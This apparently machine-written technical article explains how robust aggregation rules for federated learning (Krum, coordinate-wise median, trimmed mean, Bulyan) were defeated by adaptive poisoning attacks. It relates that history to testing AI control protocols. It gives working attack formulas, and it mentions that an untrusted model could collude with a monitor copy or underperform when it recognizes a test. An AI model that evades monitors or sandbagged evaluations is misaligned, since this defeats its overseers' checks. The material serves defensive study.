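# Broken robust-aggregation defenses and what they imply for testing AI control protocols

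## Training across many machines, and what an AI control protocol is

Distributed learning is the training of one machine-learning model on many computers at once, usually because a single machine would take too long. Federated learning is the variant in which participants such as phone owners, hospitals or banks each compute on their own records and send only the results to a central server, which combines them into one shared model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists three services that already worked this way: next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri, and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

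A participant in such a scheme can send the server wrong results, by accident or on purpose. From 2017 on, researchers proposed formulas that were supposed to combine the results safely even if a minority of participants were hostile. From 2018 on, other researchers published attacks that defeated many of those formulas. That history is relevant to the newer problem of getting useful work from AI models that developers cannot fully trust. In the approach called AI control, developers put checks around those models, and the models may know about the checks.

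### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are on the training examples. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each parameter. If the slope for a parameter is 1, raising that parameter a little raises the loss by about the same amount, so training should lower the parameter. Computing the exact gradient would take the whole dataset, so in practice a machine repeatedly estimates it from a small random sample and changes the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, and nearly all modern machine learning relies on it.

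Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the distributed version as a series of rounds. In round $t$:

1. The server sends the current parameters $x_t$ to all $n$ workers, the machines that do the computing.
2. Each worker $i$ draws a sample of data, computes its own estimate $V_i$ of the gradient and returns it.
3. The server combines the $n$ estimates with a formula $F$ and takes a step:

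$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t \cdot F(V_1, \ldots, V_n)$$

$\gamma_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. $F$ is the aggregation rule, which in 2017 was nearly always the average or something close to it. For example, if a model has a single parameter, the learning rate is 0.1 and ten workers all report a slope of 1, then the average is 1 and the server lowers the parameter by 0.1.

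In federated learning, a worker typically trains its copy of the model on its own data for a while, then sends back the difference between the new copy and the old one. The server adds the combined difference instead of subtracting a gradient, because the workers have already taken the gradient descent steps. If the workers are phones, there may be thousands to billions of them, and the server picks only a few each round. If they are banks or hospitals, there are at most about a hundred, and all of them take part every round. These details don't matter much for the arithmetic of aggregation, so we can call whatever a worker sends an "update".

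### Byzantine workers and the failure of the mean

A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything. The term comes from a computer science allegory about generals who must agree on a plan of attack while some of them are traitors. It covers breakdown as well as malice, so a stalled process and a hijacked phone both count. Blanchard and colleagues' model assumed from the start that Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule, see what every honest worker has sent and can coordinate with each other.

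Other distributed systems often mask failures by having several machines do the same computation and comparing the results. Blanchard and colleagues considered using this method to check the work in distributed training, but rejected it. If every machine repeats every other machine's work, there is no point in spreading the work out. If the machines only vote on an update without repeating the computation, none of them can tell whether it came from real data. Checking is even harder in federated learning because the server, by design, does not hold the data and sees only the updates.

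Now take the ten workers again. Nine are honest and send 1. The tenth belongs to an attacker who wants the average to come out at −5. For that, the ten numbers must sum to −50. The honest workers contribute 9, so the attacker sends −59:

$$\frac{9 \times 1 + (-59)}{10} = -5$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, one worker in ten has now made the parameter rise by 0.5, when the honest step would have lowered it by 0.1.

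Nothing here depends on the particular numbers. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the same trick works against every rule that takes a weighted sum of the updates, $F = \sum_i \lambda_i V_i$, as long as none of the weights $\lambda_i$ is zero. Let $U$ be whatever vector the attacker would like the server to use. If the attacker controls worker $n$, it sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n} U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n} V_i .$$

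When the server multiplies the attacker's value by $\lambda_n$ and adds the honest terms, everything cancels except $U$. If all the weights are 1/10, $U$ is −5 and the honest values are 1, the attacker sends −50 − 9 = −59, as before. Adding honest workers does not help. With 999 honest workers and one attacker, all equally weighted, the attacker sends −5,999. Lowering a suspicious worker's weight does not help either, unless the server lowers it to zero, which requires already knowing which worker to suspect.

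The formula assumes that the attacker can see the honest updates, but a reasonable guess is enough. Suppose the nine honest values vary a little and sum to 8.5, but the attacker assumes they sum to 9 and sends −59. The average is then −5.05 instead of −5.

The −59 is easy to spot next to nine ones, and a server that took the median of the ten values would still get 1. Robust aggregation builds on this idea by designing rules that limit what Byzantine workers can do to the model. Some of these rules discard suspicious updates, while others trim extreme values or shrink large updates to a maximum size. Krum, trimmed mean and Bulyan are among the best known. Suspicious updates are harder to identify in real training, because honest workers hold different data and so disagree with each other, and each update has as many coordinates as the model has parameters, which Blanchard and colleagues put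 as high as hundreds of billions. Each robust rule is a proposal for deciding what counts as suspicious in such a space.

### Four facts about the attacker

A claim that an aggregation rule withstands attack means little without a description of the attacker's abilities and goals, which security researchers call a threat model. For attacks on aggregation, the details that matter most are how many workers the attacker controls, whether it knows the aggregation rule, whether it sees the honest workers' updates, and what it is trying to achieve.

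Nearly all researchers, including Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, assume the attacker controls less than half of the workers, because once the attacker has a majority the honest workers are the outliers. The share they assume still varies widely. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the leading attack papers allowed the attacker up to 25% of the workers, and the leading defense papers up to 50%. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% means 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic figure at 0.1% or less for an attacker who can only corrupt the data on a device, and at 0.01% or less for one who breaks into the device and can send any numbers. Most of the attacks in this literature, including the −59 above, need the second kind of access.

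Fang and colleagues point out that a service provider may publish its aggregation rule to make the system more transparent, so an attacker can sometimes learn the rule easily. An attacker who knows the rule can compute a rule-tailored attack, which does as much damage as possible while staying within that rule's limits. An attacker who doesn't know it must use a rule-agnostic attack. This may still work, because robust rules tend to limit the influence of updates that lie far from the rest, and the attacker can keep its updates close to the others without knowing the formula. A rule-tailored attack is one kind of adaptive attack, meaning an attack designed against a particular defense.

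An attacker with full knowledge sees every honest update, while one with partial knowledge sees only what its own workers hold. Partial knowledge still helps because the captured workers have genuine data. The attacker can compute the updates those workers would have sent honestly and treat them as a sample of the other workers' updates. Fang and colleagues use full knowledge mainly to estimate how bad an attack could get, and doubt that attackers often have it in practice.

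Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), cross these two kinds of knowledge and get four attackers:

| | Full knowledge of honest updates | Partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule | The strongest attacker; unlikely in practice, but useful to an operator who wants to test a rule hard | Plausible wherever the rule is public |
| Does not know the rule | Gives an upper limit for what rule-agnostic attacks can do | The weakest attacker |

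In an untargeted attack, the attacker's goal is to lower the model's accuracy in general. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this is often hard to notice. In one of their examples, training without an attacker reaches 85% accuracy on a standard handwriting dataset, and an attack lowers that to between 78% and 82%. The provider never sees the 85% result, so it has no reason to think that accuracy has been lost.

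Unlike an untargeted attack, a backdoor makes the model err only on inputs the attacker chose, such as cars photographed against a striped background, and leaves it working normally on everything else. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) examines an attacker of this type who controls exactly one worker. This attacker needs the model to perform well on the test set, so preventing it from learning would defeat the purpose. A drop in test accuracy is therefore the right measure of an untargeted attack's success, but it is almost useless for a backdoor.

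### AI control protocols

AI control guards against the model itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a broad plan for reducing severe risks from advanced AI, uses the term for safeguards that prevent a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The developer designs these safeguards as if the model might be misaligned, without having to determine whether it is.

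An AI control protocol is a set of checks on an untrusted model, the capable system that does the work, such as writing code for a company. A monitor reviews what the untrusted model does and flags suspicious actions. The monitor can be another model, an ordinary program or a person. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, describes monitors that look at a system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity. It reports that nearly all frontier AI systems are monitored in some way, though not equally rigorously.

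Time for human review is scarce. A model might make 10,000 changes to a company's code in a day, when the staff has time to read only 100. An automatic monitor can score all 10,000 so that people read the 100 most suspicious. Catching a harmful change then depends largely on whether the monitor ranks it among those 100. The DeepMind plan recommends a layered version of this, in which a cheap monitor checks every change and passes doubtful cases to more capable, more expensive monitors.

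The choice of monitor also matters. A second copy of the untrusted model would be capable enough to monitor the first, but if the first is hostile, the second may be too, and it could approve the harmful change. The usual remedy is to use a weaker model that the developer has better reasons to trust, but this monitor is less capable than the system it oversees. The Singapore AI Safety Institute still lists how humans and weaker trusted systems can supervise stronger untrusted ones as an open research problem.

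Developers test a protocol through a contest between two teams. The blue team designs and runs the protocol. The red team controls the untrusted model, through instructions or further training, and tries to get harmful output, or a safe stand-in for it, past the checks. With a coding assistant, for example, the red team might have the model insert security holes into its code while the blue team tries to catch them. The contest measures how often the red team succeeds and how much useful work is lost by using the protocol.

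Such a test is meant to show that if a model with these abilities tried to do harm, the protocol would catch the attempt in time to prevent the damage. It does not show whether the model wants to do harm, because the red team supplies the intent. A developer can then use the result in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. The result carries over to real use only if the red team attacks at least as well as the model would on its own. The DeepMind plan therefore suggests giving red teams unrealistic advantages, and concedes that there may be a method of attack nobody on the team thought of. Models can also now often tell when someone is testing them, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute notes, and a model that recognizes the test might not attack as well as it could.

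### The question

The designers of a defense, whether an aggregation rule or a control protocol, usually pick some attacks, run them and report the damage. If $L(D, a)$ is the damage that attack $a$ does to defense $D$, the designers report the largest $L(D, a)$ among the attacks they tried. Anyone who means to rely on $D$ needs to know the largest $L(D, a)$ among all the attacks open to someone who has studied $D$ before choosing $a$. The designers' number can't exceed this one, but the definition doesn't limit how far below it may be. If a defense passes its designers' attacks, what can we conclude about how it would do against an attacker who knows the defense?

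## Krum and the median: a guarantee about distance that did not protect learning

Krum (2017) and the coordinate-wise median (2018) were among the first aggregation rules with a proof that they withstand Byzantine workers. Both proofs rely on the server's result staying close to what the honest workers sent. By 2019 researchers had beaten both rules without finding an error in either proof.

### How Krum picks an update

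Blanchard and colleagues showed that the obvious way to use closeness, picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, tolerates one Byzantine worker but not two. The point with the smallest total squared distance to a set of points is their average, so one hostile worker can move the average far from the honest updates while another submits a value equal to that average. Suppose eight honest workers send 1, one hostile worker sends −98 and another sends −10. The ten numbers average −10, so the server picks −10.

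A safer rule would average the $n-f$ updates that lie closest together, where $f$ is the number of Byzantine workers the server has to withstand. But with 57 workers, 27 of them hostile, the server would have to compare about $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ groups of updates to find the closest group. At a billion groups a second, one round of training would take more than five months, according to *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018).

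Krum is a fast substitute. For each update $V_i$, the server measures the squared distance to every other update, keeps only the $n-f-2$ smallest of these distances and adds them up:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|V_i - V_j\|^2$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $V_i$. The server uses only the update with the lowest score. In the earlier example, where nine workers send 1 and one sends −59, each update is scored against its seven nearest neighbors. Every honest update scores 0 and the hostile one scores $7 \times 60^2 = 25{,}200$, so the server uses 1.

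Krum requires $n \geq 2f + 3$. At most $f-1$ of a hostile update's $n-f-2$ nearest neighbors can also be hostile, so at least two are honest. Krum can therefore select a hostile update only if it lies fairly close to some honest ones.

Blanchard and colleagues also defined what a robust rule should achieve, and called it $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilience. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $F$ the vector the server ends up using. The main condition is

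$$\langle \mathbb{E}F, g \rangle \geq (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 > 0$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. It is positive when the vectors point less than 90° apart, so the condition requires the server's step to go downhill on average. A more technical condition keeps the length of $F$ in proportion to the length of honest updates. If a rule meets both conditions, training converges to a point where the gradient is zero.

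Krum has this property if the honest updates are accurate enough:

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|, \qquad \eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

The noise, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, is the typical distance between one honest update and the true gradient, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The factor $\eta$ gets large when many workers are hostile. If 11 of 25 workers are hostile, $\eta$ is about 59, so the proof covers a round of training only if the gradient is more than about 59 times as long as the noise. Workers can reduce the noise by computing on larger samples of data, but quadrupling the sample size only halves it.

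### The coordinate-wise median

The coordinate-wise median is simpler. For each parameter separately, the server sorts the workers' values and takes the middle one. A hostile value can shift the result by falling on one side of the middle, but making it more extreme doesn't shift the result further.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved limits on the error of a model trained this way. If a share $b$ of the $n$ workers is hostile and each worker holds $N$ examples, then for simple bowl-shaped losses the distance between the trained parameters and the best possible ones is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

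$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{Nn}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

They also proved that no rule can improve on the first two terms. The guarantee is weaker for losses that are not bowl-shaped, including those of neural networks. Training still reaches a point where the gradient is about as small as this error term, but the proof does not cover what happens after that.

The theorems also require $\sqrt{d \log(\cdot)/(n(1-b))}$ to stay below one half. The logarithm is above one in any realistic case, so this takes more than four times as many workers as parameters. Phones running a small model might meet this condition, but a few dozen machines training a neural network do not. Yin and colleagues' own experiment used 40 workers and a model of nearly 8,000 parameters, which is far outside the range of the proof.

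### What the designers tested

Since the conditions of both proofs are so demanding, the experiments carried much of the argument that the rules would work in practice.

The 2022 survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* names two kinds of attacker that Krum was supposed to stop. "Gaussian" workers send random noise, and "omniscient" workers know the gradient. In the 2017 experiments, the omniscient attacker sent the opposite of the gradient, greatly scaled up. This is the same as the −59 attack, and Krum discards updates that far from the others.

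NIPS published three reviews of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the Krum paper. The referees complained about small datasets and asked why honest workers computed on only three examples at a time. One voted against the paper because Krum was much less accurate than plain averaging until a third of the workers were hostile. None of them asked for a different attack. One asked for results closer to convergence, because 500 rounds looked like an early phase of training. The request was about how much worse Krum performs when nobody attacks, but late training is also when its guarantee stops holding.

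Yin and colleagues tested the median on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each hostile worker replaced every label $y$ with $9-y$, so that a 0 became a 9, and then computed its update as usual from the wrong labels. Yin and colleagues chose this method so that the hostile updates would have moderate values and be hard to detect. With two of the 40 workers hostile, accuracy with averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, while accuracy with the median was 87.2%.

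### One large error among many small ones

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui co-wrote the Krum paper. Less than a year after it first appeared, they and Rouault published an attack on Krum. They started from the fact that a Euclidean distance combines the differences on all coordinates into one number, so a large distance between two updates doesn't show whether they differ slightly on every coordinate or enormously on one.

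A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose honest updates scatter around their average by a typical amount $\delta$ in each of the $d$ coordinates. An honest update then lies at a squared distance of about $d\delta^2$ from the average, and two honest updates are about $2d\delta^2$ apart, because both contribute their scatter. Now the attacker takes the honest average and adds an amount $c$ to a single coordinate. The squared distance from this vector to an honest update is about

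$$d\delta^2 + c^2$$

As long as $c$ is smaller than $\delta\sqrt{d}$, the hostile update is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other.

The attacker can shift its update further by having all its workers send the same vector. The distances between the copies are zero, which lowers their scores. With $n = 2f+3$, Krum scores each update on its $f+1$ nearest neighbors. For a hostile update, $f-1$ of these are copies and two are honest, so it scores about $2(d\delta^2 + c^2)$. Once $c$ exceeds $\delta\sqrt{d}$, an honest update has only honest neighbors and scores about $2(f+1)d\delta^2$. Krum therefore selects a hostile update until $c$ reaches roughly $\delta\sqrt{fd}$, the same order of magnitude that El Mhamdi and colleagues derived for Krum.

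One test model had about 80,000 parameters and another had a million, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 283 for the first and 1,000 for the second. Even without help from other attackers, an attacker can move one parameter's update by hundreds of times the ordinary scatter, and Krum will still select the hostile update over every honest one. With the 27 attackers in the smaller test, the estimate rises to almost 1,500 times the scatter.

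In each round the attacker reads the honest updates, averages them, estimates the largest $c$ for which Krum will still select the altered average, and submits that update from all its workers. Partial knowledge is enough, because a gradient estimated from the attacker's own data is also close to the honest average. Switching to another measure of distance doesn't help much. If the server compares updates only by the largest difference in any coordinate, the attacker can shift every coordinate at once.

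All of this is consistent with the convergence proof, which guarantees that training ends up at a point where the gradient is zero. The loss of a neural network has many such points, and some of them give useless models. A large change to one parameter can move the model into a region where ordinary training finds only those. El Mhamdi and colleagues wrote that they exploited this property of the loss to make the aggregation rules converge "to ineffectual models".

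On MNIST, El Mhamdi and colleagues used 30 honest and 27 hostile workers and attacked only for the first 50 rounds. The model trained with Krum had still not recovered 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, they used 21 honest and 18 hostile workers and attacked in every round. After 1,000 rounds, the model trained with Krum had lost 33% of its accuracy. A similar rule, which picks the update with the smallest sum of distances to all the others, produced no useful model. The slow exhaustive search kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they could only run it with 11 workers.

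Almost half the workers in these tests were hostile. Krum also failed on MNIST with nine hostile workers out of 39, but there the result depended on the learning rate. At a rate of 1, the attack ruined the model. At 0.2, Krum withstood the attack, but the model learned too slowly to be useful. El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a new rule, Bulyan, which also limits each coordinate separately.

### Close to the gradient but pointing uphill

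The attack on one coordinate needs a model with many parameters, but Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, found a weakness that appears even in a model with a single parameter.

If the server takes a small step with the vector $F$ at learning rate $\gamma_t$, the loss changes by about $-\gamma_t \langle g, F \rangle$. To keep the loss from rising on average, the rule must therefore satisfy

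$$\langle g, \mathbb{E}F \rangle \geq 0$$

Xie and colleagues proposed this as the test of a robust rule and called attacks that violate it inner-product manipulation. They objected that earlier proofs only limited the distance between $F$ and $g$. Suppose a rule guarantees that $F$ is within 0.3 of the gradient. When the gradient is 1, $F$ is at least 0.7 and the step goes the right way, but when the gradient is 0.1, $F$ can be anything from −0.2 to 0.4. Gradients shrink as training succeeds, while the noise in honest updates remains, so any fixed limit on distance eventually allows a step uphill.

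This criticism applies only partly to Krum, because Blanchard and colleagues' definition of resilience already included an inner-product condition, one stricter than Xie and colleagues'. But the proof derives that condition from a bound on distance, so it works only while the gradient is much larger than the noise. Xie and colleagues noted that this requirement becomes harder to satisfy the better training goes. They wrote that the earlier guarantees were not wrong, just not enough to secure training.

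### Pushing the median to one side

To attack the median, the hostile workers all send values below the smallest honest value if the gradient is positive, or above the largest if it is negative. Take the example Xie and colleagues gave, with one parameter and five workers. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two hostile workers send −4 and −2. In order, the values are

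$$-4,\quad -2,\quad \mathbf{-0.1},\quad 0.1,\quad 0.3$$

The median is −0.1, so the server raises the parameter when it should have lowered it. The median worked in the usual sense, since its output is a value that an honest worker sent. The hostile values didn't need to be extreme. Two values of −0.11 would have produced the same median and looked ordinary.

The theorem generalizes this to the worst case, where the hostile workers are just one fewer than the honest ones. The median is then the smallest honest value. If honest values scatter with standard deviation $\sigma$ around the gradient $g$, Xie and colleagues put the average of this smallest value at or below

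$$g - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-f-1}}$$

This is negative once $g$ falls below $\sigma/\sqrt{n-f-1}$, which is about $0.29\sigma$ with 13 honest workers and 12 hostile ones. The theorem is a little too general, because honest values that are never negative can't have a negative minimum, however much they vary. But with normally distributed noise, the attacker does better than the formula suggests. The smallest of 13 such values lies on average about $1.67\sigma$ below the mean, so the attack can reverse the step while the gradient is still fairly large.

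The share of hostile workers matters a great deal. If two of 40 workers are hostile, as in Yin and colleagues' experiment, and both submit values below all the honest ones, the median moves by one place in the ranking of honest values. This shift reverses the step only where the gradient is tiny compared with the noise.

### Why a small reversal beats Krum

To attack Krum, the hostile workers all send the honest average multiplied by $-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. In Xie and colleagues' example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average about 0.217, and three hostile workers each send −0.1. With $n = 9$ and $f = 3$, each worker's score is the sum of the four smallest squared distances from its value to the other workers' values.

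For a hostile update, two of these distances are zero because the other two hostile updates are identical to it. The other two distances are to the honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is $0.1^2 + 0.12^2 = 0.0244$. For the honest value 0, the distances are to the honest value 0.02 and the three hostile values, so its score is $0.02^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0304$. The other honest values have higher scores still, so Krum selects −0.1.

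The table compares these scores with those from the same calculation if the hostile workers send −10, a reversal 100 times as large.

| Update | Score when hostile workers send −0.1 | Score when hostile workers send −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile value | **0.0244** | 200.4 |
| 0 | 0.0304 | 0.2320 |
| 0.02 | 0.0436 | 0.2020 |
| 0.14 | 0.1060 | **0.1060** |
| 0.26 | 0.1440 | 0.1440 |
| 0.38 | 0.2160 | 0.2160 |
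| 0.5 | 0.4320 | 0.4320 |

When the hostile updates are −10, they have by far the worst score, and Krum selects 0.14, a good value. In this example the attacker wins with any value between −0.04 and −0.22 and loses with any value below −0.22. Testing larger reversals would therefore have made Krum look safer.

The theorem rests on the same comparison. Let $\bar v$ be the honest average, and assume that no honest update is farther from $\bar v$ than $\bar v$ is long. In the worst case, where $n = 2f+3$, a hostile update has just two honest neighbors in its score, each at a distance of at most $(2+\varepsilon)\|\bar v\|$. An honest update has $n-f-2$ neighbors, and if honest updates are spread out enough, each neighbor is at least $\varepsilon\|\bar v\|$ away. The hostile update is therefore certain to win when

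$$2(2+\varepsilon)^2 < (n-f-2)\,\varepsilon^2$$

As the number of workers grows, the left side stays about the same while the right side keeps increasing. In effect, Krum penalizes the honest workers for their many small disagreements, and the attackers have none. The theorem requires honest updates to be spread out, so it doesn't contradict Krum's own guarantee, which applies only when those updates are close together relative to the size of the gradient.

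For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the theorem requires more than 52 honest workers, but Xie and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 showed that far fewer are enough in practice. They trained with 25 workers and, after the model had made some progress, replaced 11 honest updates with hostile ones for Krum and 12 for the median. They repeated each run ten times and tested Krum with values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.1 and 10. Krum failed for small $\varepsilon$ and still failed at $\varepsilon = 1$, where the hostile update is as long as the honest average, but it withstood the attack for large $\varepsilon$. The median failed for every positive $\varepsilon$ they tried, and training with it stopped making progress even when the hostile workers sent only zeros.

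### Why the original tests passed

The Krum paper's omniscient attacker and Xie and colleagues' attacker both send a reversed gradient, and the two attacks differ only in its length. A huge reversal is the natural way to attack an average, because a larger vector does more damage. But Krum's score grows with the square of the distance, so a huge reversal is sure to fail against Krum. Krum's designers had tested their rule with the best attack on averaging. Their threat model allowed the attacker to know the formula for the score, and anyone who used that knowledge would have tried a smaller reversal.

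Yin and colleagues tested the median with flipped labels, which Xie and colleagues think very likely produce hostile values on both sides of the honest ones. A hostile value below the middle and another above it cancel out, leaving the median where it was. Xie and colleagues didn't measure this in Yin and colleagues' setup, so it is only a plausible explanation for the result. The small number of attackers explains it at least as well, since two workers out of 40 couldn't have moved the median far wherever their values fell. The experiment showed that the median beats averaging when a few workers have bad data, but it was weak evidence about an attacker who knows that the server uses a median.

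### How much a distance guarantee can promise

Krum is still in use. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, describe it as popular, although practitioners prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of taking just one. The 2017 paper suggested MultiKrum but did not analyze it. Almost nine years later, Bareilles and colleagues, who include El Mhamdi, gave the first proof that it is robust.

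The standard definition of robustness has changed in the meantime, but it is still about distance. Researchers now compare the error of the server's result with the spread of the honest updates. For a rule $F$, Bareilles and colleagues define the coefficient

$$\kappa^* = \max \frac{\|F - \bar v\|^2}{\text{average of } \|V_i - \bar v\|^2 \text{ over honest workers}}$$

where the maximum runs over all possible updates and all choices of which workers are honest. (Strictly, it is a supremum, which the rule may approach without reaching.) Unlike the 2017 guarantee, this one doesn't lapse when the gradient gets short. It allows an error proportional to the spread, whatever the length of the gradient.

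Xie and colleagues' experiment had $n = 25$ workers, of which $f = 11$ were hostile. For those numbers, the bounds put Krum's coefficient between 6 and about 27. The worst-case error scales with the square root of the coefficient, so it is at least 2.4 times the typical spread of the honest updates. Every rule has a coefficient of at least $f/(n-2f)$, here 11/3, so no rule can guarantee an error below 1.9 times the spread. When the honest average is shorter than 1.9 times the spread, no guarantee of this kind can exclude a step uphill, whichever rule the server uses.

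With one hostile worker out of 25, the limit for the best possible rule drops to about a fifth of the spread. Krum's limit is still the whole spread, because Krum outputs a single worker's update with all its noise.

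## Trimmed mean and Bulyan: small shifts hidden in ordinary variation

The single-coordinate attack got past Krum because Krum combines the differences on all coordinates into one distance. Trimmed mean doesn't have this weakness because it examines each coordinate separately, and Bulyan applies a form of trimmed mean to updates that Krum has already selected. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) beat all three rules with a single attack that moves every coordinate a little instead of one coordinate a lot.

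### Trimming each coordinate

Yin and colleagues analyzed trimmed mean alongside the median. For each parameter, the server sorts the workers' values, removes the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the remaining $n-2f$. Suppose eight honest workers send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1, and two hostile workers each send −59. With $f = 2$, the server removes both hostile values at the bottom and the honest 1.2 and 1.3 at the top. The other six average 0.92.

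A hostile value that survives the trimming must lie within the range of the honest ones. There are only $f$ hostile workers, so a hostile value larger than every honest value would be among the $f$ largest, which the server removes. *Phocas* (2018) sharpens this argument by placing each surviving value between two particular honest ones. Trimmed mean also discards less information than the median. For bowl-shaped losses, its error bound lacks the median's extra $1/N$ term, so it matches the best rate that any rule can achieve.

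Other versions of the rule trim by distance from the median instead of by rank. One averages the $n-f$ values nearest to the median, which in the example are the eight honest ones. A stricter version averages only the nearest $n-2f$. Bulyan uses it, and so did Baruch and colleagues in their tests of trimmed mean.

### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan in 2018 to stop their own single-coordinate attack. The server combines the updates in two stages:

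1. It runs Krum on all $n$ updates, sets the winner aside, and runs Krum again on the rest, until it has set aside $n-2f$ updates.
2. For each coordinate separately, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the $n-4f$ values nearest to that median.

Bulyan requires $n \geq 4f+3$, so the first stage keeps at least $2f+3$ updates, of which at most $f$ are hostile, and the second stage averages at least three values for each parameter. With 39 workers and $f = 9$, for example, the server selects 21 updates and then averages three values per parameter. Those three values may come from different workers for different parameters.

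Krum let an attacker shift one parameter's update by hundreds of times the ordinary scatter. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that with Bulyan, the server's value for any coordinate is on average within a constant multiple of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}$$

of any honest worker's value. Here $\sigma$ is the typical length of the error in a whole honest update. If that error is spread evenly over the $d$ coordinates, $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$ is the ordinary scatter in a single coordinate. They also proved that Bulyan inherits Krum's resilience, so that training converges under the same conditions.

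In the experiments, nine of 39 workers carried out the single-coordinate attack, and Bulyan reached the same accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as averaging only the honest updates. With no attackers, Bulyan learned more slowly than averaging when each worker used very few images, but the difference became minor at 24 images per worker for MNIST and 36 for CIFAR-10.

The guarantee limits the shift in each coordinate, but an attacker can shift every coordinate by the maximum at once. A shift of $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$ in each of $d$ coordinates produces a vector of length $\sigma$, as long as the whole error of an honest update.

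### How large a shift can hide

Baruch and colleagues assume that the honest values for parameter $j$ follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. All the hostile workers send the same value:

$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

They do this for every parameter. The attacker wants $z$ to be large, but small enough that the hostile value is the median. For that, the hostile workers need a majority on their side, so at least

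$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - f$$

honest workers must happen to send something even more extreme. With 24 hostile workers out of 50, $s = 26 - 24 = 2$.

The first version of the paper sets the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations, $\Phi(z)$, to $(n-s)/n$. In the example this is 48/50, or 0.96, and a table of the normal distribution gives $z = 1.75$. But the formula treats all 50 workers as if they drew their values from the bell curve, when only the 26 honest ones do. On average, just one of those 26 lies beyond 1.75 standard deviations on the attacker's side. Later papers, such as Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, count only the honest workers:

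$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n-f-s}{n-f} = \frac{24}{26} \approx 0.923$$

This gives $z \approx 1.43$. Baruch and colleagues had apparently made the correction themselves by the time they submitted the paper to NeurIPS, because a referee report published by NeurIPS (2019) quotes the newer formula.

Even at the corrected value, two or more honest workers are more extreme in only about 60% of coordinates, because the value makes that number two only on average. At 1.75, the share is about 28%, although Baruch and colleagues wrote that the hostile value would be the median "with high probability".

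A shift this small does damage because it always points the same way. The honest workers' random errors largely cancel out over time. If a random error has a standard deviation of 1 in each round, the total after 100 rounds is typically about 10, while a constant shift of 1 adds up to 100. Krum, trimmed mean and Bulyan process each round separately without tracking the total, and a later proof shows that every rule without memory of earlier rounds has this problem.

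### Estimating the honest workers' variation

The attacker needs $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ but can estimate them without seeing any honest worker's update. It computes the updates its own workers would have sent honestly, then takes the mean and standard deviation of each parameter across them. With 12 captured workers, the estimated mean is typically off by about 0.3 standard deviations and the estimated standard deviation by about a fifth. Against Krum, a few workers are enough to make the estimate, and only one has to send the hostile update.

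This works if all workers draw their data from the same source, as when a company splits one dataset across its own machines. If the workers are hospitals with different patients, a dozen hostile ones may not represent the rest well. A NeurIPS referee asked what share of workers counts as representative, and whether the 12 hostile workers in the experiments had seen only their own data. Özfatura and colleagues instead give their version of the attacker full knowledge.

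The attacker doesn't need to know the aggregation rule either, since Baruch and colleagues used the same hostile updates against every defense. An attack that succeeds with only partial knowledge is more worrying than one that requires the attacker to see everything.

### The tests used larger shifts than the formula allows

Baruch and colleagues trained with 51 workers. On MNIST, 12 were hostile, the most Bulyan allows, and they shifted every parameter by 1.5 standard deviations. In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, ten workers (about 20%) were hostile, and the shift was 1.0 standard deviation.

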